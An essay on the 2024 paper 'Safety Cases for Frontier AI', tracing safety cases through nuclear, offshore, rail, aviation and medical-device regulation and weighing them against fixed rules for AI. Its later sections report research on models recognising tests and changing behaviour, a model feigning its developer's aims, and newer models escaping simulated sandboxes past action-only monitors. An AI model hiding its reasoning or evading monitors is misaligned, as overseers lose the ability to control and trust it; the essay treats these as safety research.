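# What "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" (2024) takes from nuclear power, aviation, offshore oil and other safety-critical industries

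## The 2024 paper and how other industries use safety cases

A safety case is a document that argues, step by step and with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. Companies that run nuclear reactors or offshore oil platforms in Britain must write one that satisfies a regulator. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published in October 2024, proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems should write them too. Marie Davidsen Buhl, Gaurav Sett, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung wrote the paper, which came out of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

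"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" argues that a developer should be able to explain why it thinks a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is a good way to work out and communicate that explanation. A company's management could read one before approving a release, and a government could use one to judge whether the company had met its legal duties. The paper recommends that developers start writing safety cases with the next generation of systems, and commit to deploying later generations only after their safety cases have passed internal review. It is more cautious about how far to trust the early safety cases, since there is no settled method for writing them for AI.

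"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" limits its proposal to catastrophic risks from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Examples of catastrophic harm include tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The paper focuses on the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its main example is the decision to deploy a system, although it suggests a safety case could also inform the decision to start training one.

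### What goes into a safety case

Buhl and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from a 2007 British military standard. They divide the definition into four components, which they illustrate with a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary AI model.

The scope states which system, safeguards, users and time period the case covers. In the sketch, the model has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free online account can use it, and a second AI system flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The scope also allows for some improvement in the model's abilities after release, but the developer must write a new case if the improvement exceeds that allowance. The objective defines "safe enough", which in the sketch means that the probability of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.

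The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims that, if all true, mean the objective is met. The sketch relies on an inability argument, the claim that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The individual claims rest on evidence, such as the results of capability tests or a report from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave. "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" does not claim that a case like this would be good enough for a real system.

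The developer first writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company then checks it, and finally a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator decides what to do. Sometimes a regulator both checks the case and makes the decision. Throughout, everyone is supposed to presume that the system is unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe.

That burden of proof distinguishes a safety case from a set of test results. A developer could publish fifty sound evaluations without explaining whether together they show that the system is safe. Similarly, a completed checklist shows that the developer followed certain practices, but not that those practices were sufficient. In a safety case, the developer has to explain in writing why the evidence shows that the system is safe enough. "We tested with the best available techniques" may be useful evidence, but the case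 has to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

When the paper appeared, sixteen AI companies had promised to publish a safety framework, and four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) had done so. A safety framework is a company-wide policy for managing severe risks. It typically lists dangerous capabilities with thresholds and promises extra protections for any system that crosses them. A framework covers every frontier system a company builds, whereas a safety case covers one, but the two can overlap a good deal. For example, a developer might build its case around the claim that a new model stays below every threshold in the framework. It would then have to defend the thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe enough to release in the planned way. Buhl and colleagues also see a benefit for frameworks, because a company can promise "sufficient" safeguards without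 listing them years ahead if it must later argue in a safety case that they suffice.

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from precedent. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from within safety engineering, reconstruct the reasoning in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* roughly as follows: safety-critical industries use safety cases, techniques from those industries can transfer to frontier AI, and so AI developers should use safety cases. They point out that if none of the techniques transfers, the precedent doesn't support the proposal. This seems right, but they overstate how much the proposal depends on precedent, since Buhl and colleagues also argue from features of the AI industry, such as its pace of change and its small number of well-funded developers. "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" has still been influential. Feakins and colleagues note that both the International AI Safety Report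 and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, draw on it to define a safety case.

### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Safety cases began in British nuclear power. According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six British industries, a fire at Windscale in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced a licensing scheme that required a safety case. Other accounts give slightly different dates. Feakins and colleagues put the formal introduction in 1965, while *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the roots of the practice to the 1950s but its conceptual basis only to the 1990s. The scheme of objectives, arguments and evidence probably owes more to the 1990s than to what the first reactor operators submitted.

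Chemical plants came next. In 1974 an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then a new regulator, set up an expert panel on major hazards. Two years later, a disaster at Seveso in Italy prompted a European directive, and British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers to write a safety report on their dangerous substances, the accidents these might cause and the measures against them. In *Safety Cases* (2002), Wilkinson, an Australian official responsible for offshore safety, remembers this as a radical step because manufacturers now had to assess the risks of their own sites.

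Offshore oil was not part of these developments until 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, endorsed the safety case, and HSE then applied it offshore. Australia studied Cullen's report and adopted a similar regime. According to Sujan and colleagues' summary of the report, Cullen emphasised that a safety case should primarily assure the operators themselves that they had approached safety systematically, and only secondarily meet the regulator's requirements.

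Safety cases also spread for reasons other than accidents. Britain's electricity board turned to an American reactor design after its own gas-cooled reactors had technical problems and high costs. A public inquiry set up in 1983 spent almost two years considering whether the design was acceptable, relying largely on a safety case written before construction. The rail industry adopted safety cases while the government was privatising the railways.

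### Who writes the case, and what depends on it

**Nuclear power.** In Britain, anyone who installs or operates a nuclear installation of a kind defined in law needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). A standard licence condition requires the holder to produce an adequate safety case, as ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) explain. The licence holder owns the case, is meant to be its main reader, and cannot delegate responsibility for nuclear safety. Directors need the case to make informed decisions, and plant staff work within the limits it sets. Independent reviewers and ONR's inspectors also read it critically.

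Operators revise a reactor's safety case over its lifetime. ONR expects the operator to have an adequate case before the project enters each new stage, according to its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*. Before construction, for example, the case must give confidence that the physical layout will not rule out safe operation later. Early versions consist mostly of claims and intentions, and the operator adds the arguments and evidence as the plant takes shape.

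**Offshore oil.** The platform's operator writes the safety case and must involve the workforce, who know what happens in practice. A group of specialists at the regulator assesses the case and can prohibit the activity if it finds serious shortcomings. Wilkinson explains that acceptance has the unusual effect of making the operator's own account of how it manages the platform legally binding, so that departing from it is an offence. The regulator also inspects the platform to check that the account is true. Wilkinson reports that some good installations submitted poor cases, while some poor installations submitted cases that made them look better than they were.

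Writing a safety case can expose problems. While preparing one for a platform built in the 1970s, an operator realised that long stretches of pressure-relief piping had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent some £6 million on modifications. The example illustrates how the process is supposed to work, but it is weak evidence of how often such discoveries happen, because it was chosen by an official with a professional stake in the method.

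**Rail.** Privatisation divided the British railway among many companies, and the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 were meant to control risk across them. Train operators wrote safety cases, which another company, the infrastructure controller, reviewed and approved. Buhl and colleagues list rail with nuclear power and petrochemicals as industries where a regulator must approve the case before granting a licence. Critics of the British system thought it merely restored the cohesion that privatisation had destroyed. Sujan and colleagues reply that modern industries need such cooperation between organisations anyway.

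**Military aviation.** In 1996 the UK Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying defence equipment, and it later wrote them into its internal rules for military aircraft. The ministry's decision to buy and accept equipment depends on the safety case. But the ministry is customer, operator, owner and regulator, so the people who judge a safety case can have little independence from those who make it. On the Nimrod patrol aircraft, a project team, its suppliers and independent advisers judged the risks. The official review of the aircraft's 2006 crash severely criticised how the safety case was built and assessed.

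"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" mentions aviation in its abstract, but its specialised aviation sources are largely military and space ones: Ministry of Defence documents, a Military Aviation Authority manual, a NASA handbook and a conference paper on the Space Shuttle's operating system. It also cites Sujan and colleagues, who looked at civil aviation and found that aircraft certification does not require a safety case. Manufacturers instead show compliance with set standards and technical requirements. Safety cases are used on the ground-based side of civil aviation, where Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has issued a manual for writing them. Sujan and colleagues remark that the airborne side has extremely low accident rates, so the safety record of airliners is not evidence for safety cases and, if anything, counts slightly against them.

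Of these industries, autonomous driving uses the technology closest to frontier AI, and its safety cases are the least tied to licensing. Buhl and colleagues cite Waymo, a self-driving car company that published its approach in 2023. Waymo writes its own safety case and uses it to make major decisions, manage day-to-day risk and build trust with outsiders. A common objective is for the car to be at least as safe as a human driver.

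ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, made conventional carmakers much more interested in safety cases, but Sujan and colleagues found that many of the resulting documents concentrated on process. In extreme cases, the documents were bulky and did little more than satisfy the standard's wording.

**Medical devices.** Infusion pumps deliver drugs and other fluids to patients at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with the pumps, and it concluded that manufacturers could have corrected many of the underlying faults during design. The FDA responded with *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which recommends that manufacturers submit a "safety assurance case" for each new or modified pump. The Federal Register notice (2014) describes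 the safety assurance case as one method of improving the pumps' safety.

The manufacturer writes the safety case, and the FDA reviews it when deciding whether to clear an infusion pump for sale. Clearance comes through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. The FDA asks for claims about the pump, evidence, and arguments that link the two. It supplies long tables of possible hazards, from air in the infusion line to a user who silences the alarm, and recommends a separate argument that the manufacturer's list of hazards is complete. Reviewers check the arguments against reports on pumps already in service. The approach is voluntary, and a manufacturer may use another that satisfies the law. According to Sujan and colleagues, the FDA limited the approach to this one type of device because it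 had no experience with safety cases, and by 2016 it had published nothing on whether incidents had fallen.

The 2024 paper does not discuss medical devices, and its only healthcare sources are two reviews it cites on safety cases in general. These are The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* (2012) and an article by Sujan and colleagues. The two are not fully independent, because both draw on the same study, a set of rapid literature reviews that experts carried out in early 2011, with two other experts checking each one. The study looked at a problem that AI now faces too, which is how a field with little experience of safety cases can borrow from fields with a lot. Sujan and colleagues concluded that healthcare organisations would do better, at least at first, to use safety cases to set out their risks than to prove to a regulator that those risks were acceptable.

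## Choosing between a safety case and fixed rules

A government that wants AI developers to control severe risks can write fixed rules, which name the tests a developer must run or the safeguards it must install, and then check whether the developer obeyed. Or it can let the developer choose its methods and ask for a safety case. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI, though they would keep some rules.

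"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" also suggests weaker uses of a safety case. A regulator could require developers to submit one without having the power to block a release, which would give its staff practice in reading safety cases before much depends on them. It could also use the safety case afterwards to judge whether a developer had been negligent in releasing a model.

### What a regulator gains and loses

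Sujan and colleagues report two standard criticisms of fixed rules. Companies can satisfy them without properly understanding their own risks, and the rules can hold back industries that depend on new technology. Buhl and colleagues similarly argue that an AI regulator may not know which safety practices are adequate, that its rules may go out of date, and that developers have little reason to do more than the rules require. A safety case makes the developer responsible for finding adequate practices, which Buhl and colleagues consider efficient because the developer has more information, money and expertise than the regulator.

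Rules for aircraft software can be slow to change. Rushby discusses DO-178C, a set of guidelines for critical airborne software, in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*. The guidelines require, for example, that each high-level requirement for the software be accurate, unambiguous and sufficiently detailed. The move from the previous version, DO-178B, took ten years. A rulebook for frontier AI that took as long to revise would be out of date for most of the time it was in use.

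But the same guidelines are also good evidence for rules, since Rushby reports no incidents due to flaws in how programmers implemented the software. Nobody really knows why the guidelines work, though, so it is hard to predict whether they would still work for autonomous aircraft or for software developed in new ways. That is a better argument against copying rules into AI than their slowness, which a determined government could reduce.

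Safety cases also have drawbacks. Anyone can read a rule and see whether a company broke it, but a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator reviewed it properly. Two reviewers may also judge the same case differently. Developers usually find rules cheaper to comply with, and they know in advance what they must do. Buhl and colleagues think a regulator could reduce the secrecy problem by publishing its review guidance, explaining individual decisions or submitting to audits.

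"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" suggests that the comparison could go either way on some points. Rules have loopholes, but a weak safety case may get past a lenient reviewer. Rules take a lot of work to write and keep current, while safety cases take a lot of work to review because each needs its own assessment. A regulator therefore needs enough staff under either approach, and the choice only affects when it needs them.

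### Six conditions, applied to AI

Buhl and colleagues list six conditions that favour safety cases and consider how far frontier AI meets them. They drew the list from earlier writing on safety cases and principles-based regulation, so it is based on expert reasoning rather than on measurements of how well regulators have done.

The first condition is that rules are hard to specify, because experts have little confidence about which precise actions would make a system safe enough. Buhl and colleagues think this likely holds for frontier AI, because the systems are new, change quickly, have many uses and lack standard designs, and nobody understands their inner workings in detail. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues still found it unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify. They add that engineers in other fields derive safety requirements from established regulations and standards,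 which frontier AI does not have. However, the same uncertainty weakens the argument for safety cases, because if experts can't say which safeguards are sufficient, a developer will struggle to argue that its own are, and a regulator will struggle to recognise a bad argument.

Rule lock-in, the second condition, means that rules are slow and difficult to change. This depends on the lawmaker as much as on the technology. Lock-in is less of a risk for a regulator that can amend its technical guidance within weeks than for one that needs a new statute each time, although the history of DO-178C suggests that expert committees can be slow too.

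Developers must also know much more than regulators. Buhl and colleagues think they likely do, because AI expertise is concentrated in the companies and some of what their staff know is hard to pass on even when the law requires them to share it. Governments have since caught up a little. Feakins and colleagues mention that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have written safety case templates and sketches, including one that argues a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. But even a government that is good at writing safety cases learns about a new model later than the company that trained it.

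Buhl and colleagues are least sure about the fourth condition, high risk. They find it difficult to rule out that future systems will be dangerous, but they call the condition only "possible" because experts disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is. Systems have become far more capable since 2024, which makes the condition easier to accept. The condition matters because the extra expense of a safety case is hard to justify for a product that could do little harm.

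The remaining two conditions are that the requirement covers few developers and that they can afford it. Both held in 2024 because only a handful of well-funded companies could pay to build frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues were unsure whether the number would stay small. It probably will, if only because "frontier" by definition means the most capable systems. But the number of companies that can build last year's frontier system changes, and a regulator would have to decide when to stop asking them for safety cases.

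The six conditions overlap, since the first two both matter because AI changes quickly and the last two both depend on its cost. But most of them hold, and together they make a reasonable argument for asking the leading developers for a safety case, though a much weaker one for requiring it of every company that trains a model.

### What the precedents require

The rules vary more than Buhl and colleagues suggest when they say that regulators in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail must approve a safety case before they license a company to build or operate a facility. In British nuclear power, the duty to have a safety case continues after the licence is granted. Offshore, an operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case before it can run a platform. At a chemical site on land, the company submits a safety report. The authorities examine it and can stop the site from operating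 if its precautions are seriously deficient, but this is a power to intervene rather than a licence.

Rail is the weakest of the three examples. Buhl and colleagues cite the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000, which are a legitimate historical precedent, but Britain replaced them in 2006 with a system of safety certificates and authorisations.

Existing regimes also mix the two approaches. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* explains that Britain's nuclear licence conditions set high-level goals and leave the operator to argue that it has met them. But where a reactor's safety depends heavily on software, inspectors' principles also call for compliance with appropriate standards and practices. Sujan and colleagues report that the change from rules to goals confused companies at times, and that regulators had to supply detailed guidance on, for instance, when an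 operator had reduced its risks as far as was "reasonably practicable".

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, on subjects from arms control to domestic safety regulation. Although a language model has little in common with a reactor, Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals respectable, and show which policies would fail if a government copied them. For example, many of the works consider an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency and conclude that its methods would suit software badly. Some therefore recommend controlling computer chips, which inspectors can find and count.

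The review included only works that explicitly drew on the nuclear field and made recommendations for AI, so it was likely to find that people who use the comparison benefit from it. But the point about differences applies well to safety cases. A nuclear operator revises its case over the many years it takes to design and build a plant. An AI developer that releases models every few months can't keep to that timetable, and a regulator who notices this will ask which parts of a safety case the developer can prepare before training finishes.

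### Do safety cases work?

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They note that practitioners mostly consider them effective, citing a 2017 NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the report the main work on the question, but say it relies entirely on a literature review and interviews in which people described their own practice. The literature it reviewed contained very little systematic empirical work.

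Rinehart and colleagues identified seven claims that supporters make for assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. Supporters claim, for example, that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better, and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues consider the seven claims too broad to test easily. They also say reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully are little more than detailed anecdotes.

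The other studies have a similar weakness. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) draws on interviews with nine practitioners, so it too is evidence of what people think of the method. Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid (2013) compared the merits of assurance cases and prescriptive certification of software, but did not compare accident rates. Sujan and colleagues looked only at areas where safety cases were already important, so their review is a poor guide to whether an industry would do better without them. They acknowledged that their rapid method could miss information or introduce bias, and called for research on both effectiveness and cost.

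Kelly, who helped develop the modern method, co-wrote the last two studies, as did Habli, who has been among the most candid about the lack of evidence. He and his colleagues argue that a safety case almost certainly has some effect, because it takes money and effort away from other safety work. The useful question is whether that effort would achieve more elsewhere, for example in meeting detailed standards written for a particular field.

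Habli and colleagues sketch a study comparing three ways of justifying airborne software: a structured safety case, a log of hazards showing that every risk is tolerable, and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess whether engineers gained a better understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards. They would use safety reports to check whether software caused fewer incidents over five years of operation.

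Habli and colleagues suggest that how much a safety case helps may depend on the system. A more rigorous and clearer argument might make almost no difference to wheel-braking software on a piloted airliner, but reduce incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport. Similarly, under a British military standard, less familiar problems and solutions should have more extensive argument and evidence, and more independent reviewers. If this is right, frontier AI is where a safety case should help most. But Habli and colleagues offer the comparison as a hypothesis, and they expect a study testing it to be expensive.

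The evidence for fixed rules is thin too. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that software in fields such as aviation has a good safety record, but that little is known about whether the standards for it "work", or even what that would mean. A government therefore has to choose based on arguments about how each approach would operate in the AI industry, because it can't look up which one prevents more accidents. The best of these arguments rest on the conditions above.

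### Capture, and the return of rules

A law that requires AI companies to produce a safety case that satisfies the regulator gives the regulator far more freedom than a law that requires specific precautions. This is a problem if the regulator's officials don't care about the worst dangers, or if ministers press them to approve a particular model in the national interest. Some critics of safety cases for AI worry that this freedom invites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

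One reply is that capture threatens every kind of regulation, and that how flexible the law should be is a separate question from whether to use safety cases. Buhl and colleagues go further, suggesting that companies may find it easier to lobby a government while it is writing rules than while it is reviewing a case. They accept that reviewers could use their discretion to do companies favours, and that a regulator that doesn't have to specify good practice may come to depend on industry for knowledge.

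The critics have the stronger argument here, at least once a law has passed. Fixed rules give companies one big occasion to lobby, whereas safety cases give them another with each new model. The small number of developers, which Buhl and colleagues count in favour of safety cases, makes this worse, because the same officials will deal repeatedly with the same few powerful companies. A sensible response is to write some minimum safeguards into law, so that developers must have them however persuasive their safety cases are. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that regulators could mandate particular safeguards.

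"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" also predicts that rules will later take over part of the role of safety cases. A regulator could use safety cases to find out what good practice looks like at the frontier, then turn it into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar idea in an earlier paper by Clymer and others, which proposed "concretising" safety arguments into hard standards. They argue that safety cases are dynamic documents meant to fit a particular system in a particular setting, and that a fixed standard would lose that fit.

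The objection has less force against Buhl and colleagues, who would reserve safety cases for the most advanced systems and apply rules to less advanced ones. Feakins and colleagues don't oppose standards in general either, since they think AI could benefit from an equivalent of the safety levels that carmakers use. But sorting systems by capability alone is risky. A filter that works when a company runs a model on its own servers may be useless once anyone can download the model and remove the filter. A rule taken from that company's safety case would have to specify the same conditions of use, or it would require a safeguard in settings where it doesn't work.

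European law already contains something close to a safety case. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the regulator a report on each model that justifies in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. However, the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and can release the model without waiting for the regulator to approve the report.

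## Writing the case: what carries over to AI and what does not

Buhl and colleagues want AI developers to start writing a safety case well before they have a system to release, developing it alongside the design as companies in other safety-critical industries do. By sketching its argument while still designing and training the model, a developer could choose safeguards that are hard to add later, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and find out early which parts of the argument nobody yet knows how to support. In nuclear power, the regulator comments on early drafts, so an operator is less likely to finish a plant before learning that its safety argument is inadequate.

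This habit carries over to AI imperfectly. An engineer can calculate much about a reactor from its drawings, but a developer learns much of what a model can do by testing it after training. So an early AI safety case will probably contain even more plans and fewer findings than an early nuclear one.

### Scope

The 2024 sketch allows for later improvement by including a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus gains from further training that uses about a tenth of the original computation. A developer can also exclude some uses, such as medical diagnosis, but the case may then have to explain how the developer will prevent them, since excluding a use doesn't stop people from attempting it.

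Most of the borrowed practice assumes a system with a known purpose. The FDA could supply tables of an infusion pump's hazards, for example, because the pump is designed to deliver fluids. A frontier model open to the public has no such specific purpose, and Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. Developers may have to write narrower safety cases for particular applications, unless methods improve enough to support a broad one.

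In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), researchers at the AI Now Institute, argue that a general safety case cannot work. They compare AI with aviation, where officials certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not "vehicles" in general. They are right about most harms, but a case about a single severe harm can partly avoid the problem. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, that holds wherever it is used, so the developer doesn't need to list every use. This is probably part of the appeal of inability arguments for models with millions of users.

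### Setting the objective

Regulators in other industries often divide risk into three regions. Above an upper limit, the risk is unacceptable. Below a lower limit, the operator need do nothing more. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Buhl and colleagues describe this as common practice, but their own sketch has only one limit, so a model whose risk is just under it would need no further safeguards.

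ALARP, the principle that risks should be reduced to "as low as reasonably practicable", doesn't fit catastrophic risks well because it weighs the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity of the harm would seem infinite. They think ALARP eases this difficulty, but it's hard to see how, since no safeguard would cost too much if the harm were infinite. Someone would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe, and safety engineers have no special authority to do that.

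British practice is also lenient on rare, large accidents. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard sites such as chemical plants, describes a policy of not enforcing reductions in "purely" societal risks. These are roughly the risks that many people will die at once even though each person's own risk is low. HSE asks companies to take cheap measures against them voluntarily. Catastrophic risk from AI is largely of this kind, so a government that copied the policy would exempt much of what Buhl and colleagues worry about from enforcement.

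"Safety Cases for Frontier AI" also mentions comparative objectives, such as the human-driver standard for self-driving cars. That comparison is possible because people do the same job and crash often enough for the crashes to be counted. There is no obvious equivalent for a model that answers millions of people at once. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a measure of risk because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

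Regulators typically set the objective, though a developer may choose its own if a reviewer checks the choice. Buhl and colleagues expect early AI cases to use an easier objective than a risk threshold. It might be qualitative, cover only a few kinds of harm, or use a capability threshold as a stand-in for risk. They want later cases to measure risk directly.

### One in ten million a year

The sketch already has a very demanding direct objective, which requires the model's yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths to be below 10⁻⁷.

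Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, sets upper targets for the radiation dose from faults that engineers must design a plant to withstand. The target is higher when the initial fault is rarer. For someone outside the site, it is 1 millisievert if the fault is likely more than once in a thousand years, 10 if it is likely between once in a thousand and once in ten thousand years, and 100 if it is rarer than that. For people on the site, the targets are 20, 200 and 500 millisieverts, with a much lower goal of 0.1.

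These doses can't be simply converted into a chance of a thousand deaths. But the sliding scale would be worth copying, because the sketch has a single threshold, at a thousand deaths. An event that killed 900 people wouldn't count, and one that killed everyone would count the same as one that killed a thousand. Khlaaf and Myers West quote an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, recommended for nuclear power. A model with a yearly chance of just under 10⁻⁷ of killing everyone would pass the sketch's test and expose each person to about a thousandth of Starr's limit. Most people would presumably want a stricter limit for extinction than for a thousand deaths.

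Nobody could show by observation alone that a model meets the sketch's objective. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is p in every year, and the years are independent. The probability of seeing none in n years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. To bring this bound down to 10⁻⁷, the developer would need about 30 million years of deployment without a catastrophe. With ten equally safe models, each would still need three million years. Having millions of users doesn't reduce the time required, because the objective applies to the deployment as a whole and all the users share one model.

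Reactor operators can't wait for enough rare accidents to measure how often they happen, so they estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of parts they can test. Many industries also grade safety functions by "safety integrity levels". In the table that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, the strictest level cuts a risk by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Suppose that someone tries once a year to commit mass murder with a model's help, and would succeed without safeguards. A safeguard at the top of the strictest level would leave a probability of one in 100,000 a year, which is a hundred times higher than a target of one in 10 million. The developer would need a second safeguard, and would have to show that a trick that defeats one is unlikely to defeat the other. Nobody has good enough failure rates for language models to start this calculation.

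### Arguments and evidence

European rail rules give a company three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. It can follow recognised codes of practice, compare its system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. Buhl and colleagues adapt all three for AI.

Following established codes and comparing a system with an existing one are both weak ways to argue that an AI model is safe, at least for now. AI has few established codes to follow. A comparison with last year's model helps only if somebody has shown that model was safe, and a company that accepted "only slightly riskier than the previous one" at every release could end up with a much riskier model. The remaining option is to estimate risk explicitly, and for this "Safety Cases for Frontier AI" borrows four kinds of argument from earlier work by Clymer and others. The developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to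 cause serious harm (inability), that outside measures would prevent it from causing harm (control), that it reliably won't cause harm even though it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have judged it safe (deference).

The sketch's inability argument sets "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and offers evidence that the model doesn't cross them. This works only if the list of capabilities is complete, the lines are in the right places, and the tests detect a model that crosses them. Even a small weakness matters when the limit on the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻⁷ per year. If the tests had a one in a hundred chance of missing a dangerous capability, the developer would still need another reason to think that a model with that capability had less than a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe.

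Developers can set the red lines by questioning experts, writing threat scenarios, making forecasts, or running "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. They run capability tests and invite outsiders to attack the model to see whether it crosses those lines. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that these techniques were plausibly adequate for the systems of the time, though experts disagreed about how valid the tests were. Some risks fit the format badly, such as a malfunction in an important setting or the diffuse effects of very wide use.

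An AI system, unlike a pump or a valve, may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect developers to need evidence about how a model works inside or how training shaped it. They add that even developers lack this understanding, and that the research fields that might supply it are young. They treat the lack of methodology and the lack of safeguards as separate problems. Practice in writing safety cases will help to develop the methodology. The lack of safeguards is no reason to delay using safety cases, because if nobody can write an adequate case for a dangerous system, its developer shouldn't deploy it.

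### When "it can't" stops being enough

Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working as models improved, and about seven months after their paper, one of the main ones began to. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, the company's first model with stronger safeguards against helping people to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these safeguards, but its policy requires them whenever it can't determine that a model is far enough below the capability threshold. It had been able to determine this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 with only the baseline protections.

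With Opus 4, Anthropic had to argue that its safeguards would stop a dangerous user. Separate AI classifiers check what users type and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find ways around them. More than a hundred security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run it without safeguards, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's computers. The company aimed the deployment safeguards at "universal" jailbreaks, which reliably extract long chains of dangerous information, and expected people to discover new ones. Its tests suggested that it could reduce jailbreaking substantially, but this is much less precise than a yearly probability. Anthropic still argued from inability when it concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection.

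Control arguments have since run into problems too. Many of them depend on a monitor, often a second AI model, that reads an AI agent's actions and written reasoning and stops the agent before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what that reasoning shows when asked to change it. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the newer ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the underlying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated. Marie Buhl, the lead author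 of the 2024 paper, co-wrote the report.

Developers need control arguments because their models have become more capable, but the same progress is weakening the evidence for control. By the 2024 paper's standard, a developer that can't support either kind of argument should hold the model back.

### Is safety engineering the right model?

Feakins and colleagues, who are safety engineers, think AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. One of their objections is that AI researchers tend to call a model safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Engineers do test aircraft engines, for instance by simulating bird strikes, but they make them safe mainly through decisions taken throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues grant that Buhl and colleagues "briefly" cover the whole life of a system. "Briefly" is fair, since the 2024 paper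 gives the subject about a page.

Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Engineers first identify potential sources of harm and then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, whereas AI researchers usually start from a list of alarming capabilities. Feakins and colleagues ask, for example, whether a model that pursues a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it threatens billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. The sketch in the 2024 paper includes a risk identification report in its evidence but gives no guidance on writing one. This gap is probably not all due to neglect, since Buhl and colleagues observe that many known risk assessment techniques are difficult to apply to an opaque system with open-ended uses.

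Feakins and colleagues illustrate their preferred approach with two hazardous events, a model helping to make weapons and a model only pretending to share its developer's aims. For each, they look for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For example, a developer can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because refusal training is unreliable, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk then does so and records the decision.

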